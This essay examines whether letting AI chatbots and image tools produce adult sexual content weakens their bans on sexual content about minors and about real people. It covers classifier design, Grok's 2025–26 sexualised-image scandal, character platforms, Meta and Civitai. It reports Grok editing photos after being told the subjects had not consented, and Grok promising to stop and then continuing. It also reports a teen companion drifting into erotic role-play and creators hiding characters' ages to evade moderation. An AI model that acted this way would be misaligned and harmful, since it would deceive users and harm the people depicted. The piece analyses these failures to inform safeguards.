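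Anthropic had earlier found Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 on child safety. A series of such comparisons is less reassuring than a single one, because each model could be slightly worse than the last and still count as comparable. With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation on claude.ai. Anthropic later found that safety instructions in the system prompt made Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better in both single messages and longer conversations. These instructions are easy to add, but apps that other firms build on the model don't automatically include them.

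*Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports child-safety results comparable to those of its predecessors, both in single messages and over several turns. The model wrongly refused 0.04% of harmless requests in this area, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. In multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, the share of appropriate responses rose from 64% to 94%, which the summary attributes to updated graders. If a change in grading can account for much of a 30-point rise, comparing different companies' multi-turn scores would be a mistake.

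All these models operate under a ban or something close to one, so few of the test conversations can have included a long explicit scene that the model was allowed to write, followed by a request it had to refuse. The results are therefore a baseline for models under a ban and do not show how a permissive model would compare.

OpenAI's rules for teenagers come somewhat closer to gated permission, because they require one model to apply different limits to different users. In OpenAI's evaluation with the protections for teenagers switched on, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on sexual content. The rules also forbid romantic role-play with teenagers, which removes one of the usual starting points for escalation. But these rules only make a model stricter than usual, whereas a company that permits adult sexual content would need its model to be looser than usual with some users while still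 enforcing the three prohibitions.

### Judging the whole conversation

OpenAI already tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can usually be seen only from the whole conversation. Astra improved on all of these tests. OpenAI also ran the tests with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations.

OpenAI screens for biological and cyber misuse in two stages. A fast classifier flags messages on those subjects, and a slower model then compares the flagged material with a written policy and blocks what the policy forbids. A similar system for erotica would resemble the pair of filters in the earlier worked example, except that the second filter would read the whole story so far.

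The slower stage would have much more to do if the company permitted sexual content, because the company could no longer stop a conversation as soon as the first filter flagged it. If each of the 200,000 sexual conversations in that example lasted 30 turns, the company would need 6 million checks a month, and the text to check would grow with every turn.

### Re-checking ages and consent

A more specific defence is to record each character's age, whether the characters consent, and whether any of them is a real person. The system updates this record at every turn and checks the next reply against it before the user sees it. A new detail about a character's age can change whether scenes the model has already written are permitted, so the system has to check the earlier text as well.

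Repeated checks also produce repeated mistakes. Suppose a check wrongly flags 3% of permitted turns and its errors are independent. Over 30 turns, it would interrupt about 60% of permitted conversations at least once:

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

To interrupt only 3% of conversations, the check would need an error rate of about 0.1% per turn. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a check that wrongly flags a short woman as a girl on one turn will probably do so on the next. The true share of interrupted conversations would then be between 3% and 60%. The same correlation also weakens the defence, since a check that misses a minor once will probably miss her again.

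### Ending the scene

If a model refuses a request and the conversation continues, the explicit text stays in the model's context and the user can try again. The company can instead end the scene and start a new conversation without that text. This is stronger than a refusal but much milder than closing the account, so it suits cases the system cannot classify with confidence.

Some of OpenAI's safeguards for higher-risk uses are classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations as it writes a reply and pause the text if they detect a pattern that often precedes harmful content. A separate check then determines whether to block the reply or let it continue, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model. For erotica, they would work only if permitted and prohibited scenes produced different patterns inside the model. This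 is uncertain because the model may use much of the same internal mechanism to refuse similar categories of content.

### Account-level signals

A user may come close to prohibited content once by accident, but probably not in many conversations. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says it improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations. It also trained the model so that the company can increase refusals for users it considers high-risk. For biological and cyber misuse, OpenAI may respond to a pattern of escalation with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, suspension or a ban.

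A company that permits erotica could similarly reimpose the blanket ban on accounts that repeatedly approach prohibited content. Most adults would keep their access, and the stricter rule would apply to the people most likely to test it. But OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in areas where lawful and harmful uses overlap, as they do in erotica. The system would also have to distinguish conversations that the user escalated from those that the model escalated, as Gemini and DeepSeek did in Lai's study. OpenAI can act against an individual user of another firm's service that runs on its API if the firm sends an identifier with that user's messages.

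### A study that would isolate the effect of permission

Researchers could train two versions of one model, with the same filters and the same training on the three prohibited categories, that differ only in whether they write erotica about consenting adults. Automated users would try, over many turns, to lead each version to prohibited content. The difference in how often the two versions produce it would measure the overall effect of permitting erotica for a fixed set of users, but not the effect of any change in who uses the service.

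A further test could explain that difference. The researchers would have both versions continue from the same long non-sexual story in half the trials and from the same explicit scene between adults in the other half. If the permissive version failed more often than the other version after both, the training had probably weakened its refusals. If both versions failed more often after the explicit scene than after the story, the context would be at least partly responsible, and a ban would help by preventing such scenes.

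One grader should judge every conversation in full and record the turn at which the model first fails and how many permitted stories the safeguards interrupt. The researchers would need about 3,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level.

For sexual content about minors, researchers would need a lawful substitute, much as Creţu and colleagues used glasses in studying image models. For example, they could forbid both versions from writing sex scenes with left-handed characters and measure how long each one follows the rule. The results would probably overstate the failures, because developers train their models much more thoroughly against sexual content about minors than researchers could against an arbitrary rule. Comparing the two versions would still be informative if both had learned the substitute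 rule equally well at the start.

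## Grok, a general-purpose system that permitted adult content

Nobody has published a study like that. The closest real case is Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that began to offer adult content in 2025. Its maker, then called xAI, kept its ban on sexual content about minors. But by January 2026 Grok was posting so many sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children, that researchers could only estimate the number from samples.

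Some of Grok's failures look like enforcement spillover. But the largest, the large number of pictures of strangers in bikinis, seems to have resulted more from a photo-editing feature xAI released that winter.

### The "spicy" setting and the companions

In spring 2025, xAI asked employees on its human data team to pledge to work with sexual and otherwise disturbing material. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, describe this as part of a push for growth in which xAI also released sexualised companions (chatbots with their own personalities) and ignored internal warnings. By September, according to Business Insider, Grok had a flirtatious female avatar that could strip on command, a chatbot with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes, and a "spicy" setting for images and video.

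In August 2025, Grok's spicy setting produced topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, used it. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* quotes Weatherbed, who had not asked for nudity. Two of the chatbots in Lai's study similarly replied more explicitly than the user had asked. Either a list of famous names or a ban on nudity would have stopped the videos, and Weatherbed noted that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against both nudity and celebrity deepfakes. xAI had given up the ban and apparently had no working check on names to replace it.

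Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them had dealt with sexually explicit material, including requests for CSAM, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Futurism adds that the material included AI-generated depictions of child sexual abuse.

These interviews can't show how often Grok complied with such requests, because reviewers would see the requests even at a company with excellent safeguards. They are better evidence of the burden on reviewers. A company that trains its model to write erotica needs people to read a lot of it, and some of what they read will be prohibited. Nobody has published comparable interviews with workers at a company that bans erotica, so the extra burden is unknown.

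### What xAI told the model about age

xAI gave Grok a set of safety instructions at the start of every conversation. The GitHub user pre63 posted a copy under the title *Safety Instructions*, last active in December 2025. It is a third-party copy, but other accounts match it on the important points. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, quotes the same line about age from xAI's public system prompt. Yona, in *Tennessee Teens Bring Class-Action Suit Against Elon Musk and xAI*, reports that a lawsuit against the company quotes instructions posted in November 2025 with much the same wording.

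In these instructions, xAI told Grok that there were "no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". It also told Grok to "assume good intent" and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. As an example, it wrote that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily imply underage.

Under a blanket ban, a company has little need for such a clause, because the model refuses an explicit story whatever the character's age. Once the company permits erotica, the model has to interpret words like "girl" and "teenager". Writers of erotica often call grown women girls, and some teenagers are 18 or 19. A model that treated either word as a sign of a minor would refuse many permitted stories, and users would complain. The clause prevents those refusals, but it also means these words no longer help the model identify stories that do involve minors.

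Suppose that 10,000 sexual requests a month contain one of the two words, and that 300 of them concern a minor. A model that refuses them all blocks those 300 but also wrongly refuses the other 9,700. A model that ignores the words and looks for other evidence, such as a stated age or a school year, might catch 200 of the 300 and miss 100. These figures are invented, but any company that permits sexual content has to make a similar choice. xAI could have been more cautious, for example by telling the model to fulfill such requests only if the text made clear that everyone in the scene was an adult.

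The same instructions still forbid CSAM, "including any fictional depictions", but xAI raised the amount of evidence the model needed before it applied that rule. The model was to refuse only requests that showed "clear intent", and an ambiguous word was not enough. This is close to the definition of enforcement spillover, because xAI kept the list of prohibited content the same but made part of it harder to enforce for the sake of permitted content.

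Salvaggio suspects that the clause did more harm than that. He compares it to telling someone not to think of an elephant, and suggests that mentioning "teenage", "girl" and "underage" together might make the model more likely to disregard the words or even emphasise them. This is speculation, but xAI could easily test it by giving Grok the same requests with and without the clause. The clause is a general instruction that doesn't mention images, so its effect on the image generator is particularly uncertain.

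The instructions contained little to enforce for the other two prohibited categories. Permission for "dark or violent themes" presumably covers stories about the rape of invented adults by other invented adults. If so, xAI chose to permit that part of the non-consensual category, and such a story was not an enforcement failure. The copy of the instructions lists twelve disallowed activities, including cyberattacks and illegal drugs, but not sexual depictions of real people. It also tells the model not to enforce "additional content policies". Any safeguard xAI had against sexual depictions of real people was elsewhere in the system.

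### The photo-editing release

On December 29, 2025, X, the social network Elon Musk also owns, gave users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav. People soon used it to remove clothes, put women in bikinis and pose them sexually. As Lawfare explains, a user could publicly reply to a woman's post asking Grok to put her in a bikini. The altered picture would appear in the replies, and she would get a notification each time.

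*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that counted as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. Grok typically refused to make nude images, but it complied with requests to edit photographs to show their subjects in revealing clothes. Many of these images, like the video of the woman in the tight dress that Meta's specialists left up, were therefore not explicit enough for a general ban on pornography to cover.

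Salvaggio points out that Grok already marked some images as unsafe for work and made users click to see them, so xAI was evidently running some kind of sexual-content filter on finished pictures. A company that bans sexual content can use such a filter to block pictures, but xAI used it to label them. For pictures that the filter recognised, permitting adult content therefore removed a working layer of enforcement. xAI could have kept the block for edited photographs of real people and used the label for everything else, since the system could detect requests to alter an existing photograph.

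On January 9, X restricted the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not change what they could make. On January 14, it added technical restrictions on undressing people. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the company eventually blocked altered images of "real people in revealing clothing" worldwide and blocked newly generated ones where they were illegal.

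### Counts of the images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's public output was sexualised. The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group. CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly on X over 11 days (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). It found that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

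The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and called its estimate conservative. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, looked at an earlier week that began before the editing feature came out.

| Group | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
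| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

Despite their different definitions, the three figures are close enough to show that a large part of what Grok posted was sexualised. But they don't measure how many prohibited images got through. CCDH included people in swimwear and underwear, and it did not examine the prompts or whether anyone had consented. A picture that a woman asked Grok to make of herself on a beach would count the same as one that a stranger made to humiliate her, and so would a picture of someone who doesn't exist. xAI's rules permitted an unknown share of the 3 million images.

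The estimate for children is closer to a count of enforcement failures. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's figure of about 23,000 sexualised images of children. That figure rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It also depends on how a human or automated classifier judged each person's age from the picture.

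AI Forensics got a lower figure. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2% of its 20,000 images the person looked no older than 18. In 30 of these, a girl or a young woman was wearing a bikini or see-through clothing. Thirty in 20,000 would correspond to about 6,900 in CCDH's 4.6 million, less than a third of CCDH's estimate. The difference may be due to AI Forensics' earlier dates or narrower definition. The number of failures involving children was probably at least in the thousands, but there is no much more precise figure.

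None of the groups compared Grok with a general-purpose model that banned adult content, or with Grok before it permitted such content. They also couldn't see how many requests Grok had refused. The counts therefore show that the harm was large, but not what the miss rate was or whether permitting adult content increased misses.

### Tests after the restrictions

CP24 (2026) reported on January 14 that AI Forensics found bikini-like images on X seemed to decrease after the company's changes. However, AI Forensics also found that Grok treated pornographic requests inconsistently between public use on X and private chats on Grok's website.

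Reuters tested Grok more systematically. Nine of its reporters, in the United States and Britain, uploaded photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told it that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to this. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

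In a second round, on January 27 and 28, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases, or 67%. Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate reflected a change at xAI or chance. If nothing had changed and the prompts were independent, a gap of at least this size would appear about one time in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it returned a generic error, gave no reply or drew a different person who appeared to be AI-generated, so some apparent refusals may have been malfunctions.

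These failures are hard to blame on the difficulty of recognising consent, and a better consent classifier would not have prevented them. The reporters stated that the person had not consented, and Grok edited the photograph anyway. Ashley St. Clair, who is suing over images of herself, told PBS that Grok confirmed she did not consent and said it would stop, but then produced more.

When Reuters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same prompts, all three declined every time. Their explanations suggest that the difference from Grok came from a rule about real people, which a company that permits erotica could also use. ChatGPT's refusals cited editing someone's image without their consent, and Llama's cited content that could distress a survivor of sexual violence.

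The rivals' record before the scandal also makes a ban on adult content look less important. According to Michigan Public (2026), Google, OpenAI and xAI all updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users strip people down to bikinis. Google and OpenAI both banned pornography at the time, but their tools still produced these images, probably because a bikini is not explicit. When NPR, the American public radio network, tried "put her in a bikini" in July 2026, Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused, and a free version of Grok returned an error in loading images. The test used only one prompt, and Grok's error may have been a safeguard or a fault.

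In its January 2026 risk assessment, Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that rates media for families, found that Grok used sexually violent language even in its Kids Mode. The organisation's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that in long conversations, Good Rudi, the companion meant for teenagers, began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and allowed erotic role-play that should have been available only to adults.

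This looks like escalation, and permitting adult content probably contributed to it more directly than it did to the bikini pictures. If xAI had not built erotic companions, the teenagers' companion could not have switched to their voices. Erotic role-play with a real minor counts as sexual content about a minor, so the failure also falls into a prohibited category. Common Sense Media's finding doesn't establish how often this happened. A company could reduce the risk by running the two kinds of companion on separate models.

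### Permission and the other possible causes

xAI permitted adult content for months before the flood of images on X. The flood came when the company let people edit photographs in public, and it subsided on X after the company restricted that kind of editing, while pornography remained available elsewhere in Grok. If permission had been the main cause, one would expect a large rise earlier and less improvement from a rule about real people. The timing therefore points to the editing feature as the immediate cause.

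Still, the two may have worked together. Google and OpenAI offered editing tools that could make bikini pictures, but neither company's tools were used to make them on this scale. One explanation is that xAI had told its model to be permissive and had advertised the fact, which attracted people who wanted sexual images and gave them reason to expect success. Another is that Grok posted its pictures directly to X, while most other image generators show the result only to the person who asked for it. Everyone on X could see which requests worked, and Lawfare reports that requests rose sharply once people knew that Grok would comply. Public posting also made Grok's failures much easier to count than those of its rivals, so some of the apparent difference between the companies may reflect what researchers could see.

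The effect of xAI's management is harder to separate from the effect of permitting erotica. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a company that wanted more users and disregarded internal warnings. The pressure to gain users could have led xAI both to permit erotica and to neglect its safeguards. In that case, a company with cautious managers might permit erotica and have much better safeguards. Such a company might also decide, after looking at Grok, that permitting erotica isn't worth the extra work.

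Riana Pfefferkorn, whose earlier remarks to Business Insider supported the case for a ban, gave PBS a more general explanation. She couldn't see Grok's internal systems, but she said effective safeguards are difficult to implement because users find creative ways around them, even when a platform acts in good faith. Companies that ban adult content face the same difficulty. That difficulty doesn't explain the Reuters results, though, because the reporters used no creative workarounds and told Grok outright what was wrong with their requests.

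Permitting adult content matters more where the prohibited images were explicit. Yona describes a lawsuit, filed on March 16, 2026, in which three teenagers from Tennessee say that a man used Grok's spicy mode, through another company's product, to turn innocent photographs of them from school yearbooks, dances and social media into sexual images and videos. The police arrested a suspect in late December 2025, so the abuse seems to have begun before the editing feature reached X. The teenagers' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026), claim that xAI refused to adopt prevention measures that every other major AI company uses.

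No court has tested these allegations. If accurate, they describe the kind of failure that the argument for a ban predicts. The images were plainly sexual, so an ordinary sexual-content filter could have blocked them. A company that allows adult content would instead have needed to recognise a real person, or a minor, in the uploaded photograph, which OpenAI's test results suggest is feasible. xAI would also have had to apply that check to customers' products, where another firm controls much of what users see.

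The topless celebrity videos fit the same pattern, but the bikini pictures do not, because a ban on explicit content would have allowed most of them. A ban on anything that sexualises a person would have stopped them, but it would also have blocked some swimwear advertising and holiday photographs. A rule against putting real people in revealing clothes would have stopped them while blocking fewer legitimate images, and xAI adopted roughly that rule in January.

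### The investigations and the British restrictions

Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). It welcomed X's new measures three days later but kept the investigation open. The European Commission opened its own on January 26.

Ofcom's powers over chatbots have gaps, so it could not investigate how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok service. It has instead examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators responded. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom says it is now determining whether X complied with its duties. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before a final decision. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the update to October 14 and records that Ofcom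 narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Even a finding against X would therefore provide little evidence about whether permitting erotica weakened Grok's safeguards.

In the same update, Ofcom reports finding a fault in X's age gate that, in certain circumstances, let accounts not verified as belonging to adults reach pornography. X has since changed its service so that content labelled as pornography is consistently restricted for accounts that haven't completed an age check.

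The company went further on the standalone Grok service. According to Ofcom, the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes there in January. Reuters' testers, some of them in Britain, still got such images from Grok at the end of that month, so the block may have come after the tests or missed some images. After more discussions with Ofcom, the company later stopped people with British IP addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with Grok's image generator. It also stopped the companions, including the avatar Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with users in Britain.

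Ofcom describes these steps as protection for children who might come across pornography, not as a way to reduce deepfakes or CSAM. The steps also restrict adults. An adult in Britain can pass an age check to see pornography on X but can't generate any on Grok. For pictures and companions, the company has in effect gone from permitting adult content to banning it in that one country.

The British block allows a comparison that researchers have so far lacked. The company could measure how often British users asked for prohibited images before and after the block, how often they got them, and whether those figures changed in countries where Grok still makes pornography. A larger fall in Britain would be evidence that permitting pornography had caused some of the failures. The company would have to correct for other safeguards it introduced at about the same time, and for people in Britain who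 use a virtual private network to appear to be elsewhere. Those people may include many of the users most determined to get prohibited images, so the British figures could overstate the block's effect.

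## Other services that allowed adult content and forbade the rest

Grok both allowed adult content and had a public photo-editing tool, so it is hard to tell how much harm each caused. Other companies have allowed adult content in different products, mostly character platforms, where users write a personality for a chatbot and then talk or role-play with it. Leaked and public data from these services also give some idea of how often people ask for prohibited content, for which the worked example had to use an invented figure.

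### What exposed prompts reveal about demand

UpGuard (2025), a security company, searched the internet in March 2025 for badly configured servers running llama.cpp, free software for running a language model on your own computer. It found about 400 at any one time, and 117 addresses where anyone could read the prompts. Three of these were running long erotic role-plays. Two were busy, so UpGuard recorded their prompts once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios (4.6%) involved sex with fictional children aged 7 to 12.

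This figure has a denominator, which is rare in this area, but the sample is tiny. If every scenario came from a different person, sampling error alone would give a range of about 2% to 10%. One person may have written all five, which would widen the range. UpGuard counted scenarios, not messages, so the share of messages could be higher or lower. The servers probably belonged to hobbyists, and people who want prohibited content have good reason to prefer a private server to a large company's chatbot, so I expect a lower share on a service like ChatGPT.

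The worked example assumed 2% for all three prohibited categories together. At 4.6%, the same category classifier's precision would rise from 38% to about 59%, but it would miss about 920 prohibited conversations a month instead of 400.

A much larger leak gives less information about the share of requests that sought forbidden content. In September 2024, someone hacked Muah.AI, a site offering "uncensored" AI partners. According to *Muah.AI Data Breach*, an entry in Have I Been Pwned's catalogue of leaked data, the breach exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with image prompts, many of which described child exploitation. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports many attempts to create chatbots that would role-play such abuse. In *Weekly update 421*, the security researcher Troy Hunt wrote of "an enormous volume of requests for CSAM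 material".

None of the reports gives the total number of prompts, so even a large number of requests could be a small share. In a database of 10 million, for example, 100,000 requests would be only 1%. The prompts also don't show what the site produced. Kotaku's *AI Companion Site Hacked, Data Reveals Users Trying To Simulate Child Abuse* could say only that users were "possibly succeeding". The leak therefore provides neither a base rate nor a miss rate.

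Many of the email addresses appeared to be personal accounts with users' real names, as 404 Media noted, yet their owners still asked for illegal material. This bears on whether an identity check would deter such requests, but giving an email address to a site that advertises itself as uncensored is very different from showing a passport to a company that reports users to the authorities.

### Character platforms

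Graphika's *Character Flaws* (2025) examined five character platforms and found more than 10,000 chatbots that portrayed sexualised minors or offered sexual role-play involving minors. Almost all were on one platform, Chub AI, which had 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 labelled as underage and available for paedophilic scenarios. The other four platforms (Character.AI, SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) had just over 100 between them.

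Graphika, which analyses online networks, found the characters by searching for particular terms and did not chat with any of them. It did not report how many characters each platform had in total, so its count doesn't show what share these were. The count is also a poor measure of use, since some characters had tens of thousands of chats and others may have had none.

Graphika found far fewer characters openly labelled as minors on SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI than on Chub AI. Those three platforms also have characters that may produce adult content, so permission can't by itself explain Chub AI's figure. The three may have better moderation, or their creators may be better at concealment, since Graphika lists hiding a character's age among the methods creators use to avoid moderators.

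Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked four companies how they enforced their rules from July to September 2025. The table gives some of their answers, as published in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. eSafety did not verify the answers.

| Service | Adult content | Trust and safety staff | Confirmed user reports of child sexual exploitation material | Models whose output the company checked for new material of this kind |
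|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Filtered | 37 | 1,527 | All relevant models |
| Chai | Users can switch it on | 6.5 | 8 | All relevant models except one hosted by a partner |
| Chub AI | Users can switch it on | 0 | 47 | None |
| Nomi | Depends on how the user sets up the companion | 0 | 2 | Half |

Character.AI, which filtered adult content, had by far the most confirmed reports, partly because of its size. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) gives it more than nine times as many monthly visits as Chub AI. But it had more than 30 times as many reports, and much of the remaining difference is probably due to Character.AI having people to receive and confirm them.

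Chub AI's 47 reports all concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, which are people or organisations with recognised expertise. A few months earlier, Graphika had found about 11,000 labelled characters on the platform. Unless Chub AI had removed nearly all of them by July, the low number of reports mostly reflects how few people were looking or complaining.

Character.AI also confirmed 3,164 reports of pornography, even though it bans sexual content and its filters were supposed to block such material.

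The permissive companies lacked many of the safeguards that gated permission depends on. Chub AI relied on a list of blocked words and phrases to screen prompts for new child abuse material, and it applied the list to only 56% of its models. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for such material. Neither Chai nor Nomi told eSafety that it reported the material to the authorities, and none of the four companies had a robust age check. These services show what happens when a company permits adult content and does little else, so they are weak evidence about a company that first builds a good category classifier and a working age gate.

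### A comparison within the same platforms

Wei and colleagues asked characters on 16 platforms 5,000 questions from a general safety benchmark. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models.

Nine of the platforms allowed some characters to produce adult content and forbade it for others, which allows a comparison within one company. On all nine, the characters allowed to produce it gave unsafe answers more often than the others, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The researchers did not count adult content as a failure for the characters allowed to produce it, so the difference came from other subjects, such as illegal activities or toxic language. They suggest that optimising a character for adult content may unintentionally weaken its other safeguards.

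That would be enforcement spillover, and I know of no closer evidence for it from services in everyday use. But users write the characters, and someone who writes an erotic character may also make it cruel or criminal, so the adult characters might have given worse answers even if the platform had banned explicit scenes. The benchmark also has no separate category for any of the three prohibited kinds of content.

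The stricter setting did not work especially well either. On average, characters that were supposed to avoid adult content gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about it.

Wei and colleagues also found that the most popular characters were less safe than a random selection of others on 13 of the 16 platforms, significantly so on eight. If users prefer the less safe characters, a platform that tightens its safeguards may lose traffic to one that doesn't, which is a reason to doubt that platforms will fix the problem on their own.

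### Services that did comparatively well

LoveScape, which allows adult characters, had the best overall result. It gave unsafe answers to just under 39% of the questions, compared with about 80% for Joyland, the worst platform. Character.AI came third despite its filters. So a company's choices about its models and safeguards can matter more than whether it permits adult content.

LoveScape is still an imperfect example. Each of the ten general-purpose models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 25% of the questions, and LoveScape's adult characters did significantly worse than its other characters. The test also doesn't measure how well LoveScape recognises a minor or a real person in a sexual story.

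Nomi told eSafety that users can't share their characters or upload pictures for the service to copy someone's likeness, and that it blocks certain words and descriptions to prevent characters who appear to be minors. The restriction on pictures is a particularly good idea because Nomi doesn't have to work out who is in a photograph or whether they consented, though a user could still describe a celebrity in words. Nomi had only two confirmed reports, but its characters are private, so other users rarely see anything they could report.

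Nobody seems to have published good evidence that any service permitted adult content and successfully enforced all three prohibitions. This is partly because hackers, journalists and regulators have drawn attention to services that failed, while a service that refuses prohibited requests gives them little to report. To demonstrate success, a company would have to let outsiders test its service or publish its own miss rates, and the small companies on these lists have had little reason to do either. The known cases therefore probably make permitting adult content look worse than a random sample would.

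### Meta's exception for romantic role-play

Meta is a much larger company with long experience of moderation. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit chatbot content. The newspaper's testers found that Meta's own assistant and user-created characters would engage in sexual role-play, even with accounts registered to minors. Some conversations used celebrity voices that Meta had licensed.

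Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over a 30-day period. It still stopped accounts registered to minors from using its main assistant for sexual role-play, while adults could continue with romantic role-play.

The accounts in these tests listed the user's age, so Meta's software did not have to estimate it. The original ban required the assistant to refuse explicit role-play with everyone. Once Meta made the exception, the assistant had to treat adults and minors differently, and it failed to. I think this is a clearer case of enforcement spillover than Grok's bikini pictures, because the failures came directly from the permission. The failures were also comparatively easy to fix for accounts with a truthful age.

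The 0.02% figure is reassuring about the typical conversation, but it still means that one response in every 5,000 is sexual. At that rate, if teenagers received 100 million responses in a month, 20,000 would be sexual. Some of those might be harmless, and a single long role-play could account for dozens of them, so the number of teenagers affected is hard to estimate.

### Civitai

Users of Civitai share image models, including small add-ons called LoRAs that teach an existing model a new subject or style. For years the site allowed both adult images and models of real people, but forbade using those models to make adult images. According to 404 Media, one of its early safeguards blocked prompts in the site's own image generator that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms.

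That safeguard could not cover what people did with the models after downloading them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models labelled as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that models of real people made up 15.27% of the 221,304 items it surveyed, and that Civitai had a leaderboard for the creators of celebrity models. Somebody who downloaded a model of a real person and an adult model could combine them on their own computer, where Civitai could not enforce its rule.

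The site also let users offer small payments, called bounties, for models or images they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 48% were for adult content, and the weekly share had passed half by September 2024. Of the 323 requests for depictions of real people, 289 targeted women and 24 were explicit.

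Those 24 were about 1% of the adult requests, which gives a second rough base rate, this time for the category of real people. It is best read as a minimum. Requests were public and the site's rules forbade this kind, so anyone who wanted such content had a reason to ask for something that looked innocent. Most bounties were for LoRAs, and a LoRA of an actress's face works just as well for pornography whether or not the request mentions it.

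Civitai had a notice for requests about real people saying that only images suitable for work were allowed. It appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the explicit ones (14 of 24), where it mattered more. The exact difference is uncertain because there were so few explicit requests.

Ghosh and colleagues also found four requests in which the user claimed that the person depicted was himself or his spouse. In one, the user said that the woman was his wife only after others questioned the ethics of the request. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm or deny that she had agreed.

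In August 2024, Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people, but the requests continued. *Deepfakes on Demand* records a substantial jump in new celebrity models on the site that month. Some users may have switched from requesting models to uploading them, though a technical advance could also explain the jump.

Payment companies had more effect on Civitai than the site's own rules. Under pressure from them, Civitai banned depictions of incest and several fetishes and stopped people from earning money on content with real people's likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still had to suspend card payments from May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned all AI models that depict real people, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People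 Content Deals Major Blow* attributes to the same pressure and to new laws in the United States and Europe.

The final rule is much easier to enforce than the original one. Civitai now forbids models of real people, so it no longer has to work out whether someone will use one for pornography. It did this without banning adult content, much as xAI restricted edits of real people while pornography stayed available elsewhere in Grok. But users also lose harmless models, such as one for putting an actor in a science-fiction scene. Some of the earlier restrictions, including those on fetishes, had nothing to do with the three prohibited categories.

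The ban on real people also came late. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. That is about a seventh of the earlier count of celebrity models, and it excludes the copies already on people's computers. For a service that distributes models, the first months of a permissive rule may therefore matter more than any later correction, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers can change the rule for everyone at once.

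### Tumblr's ban and the partial return of nudity

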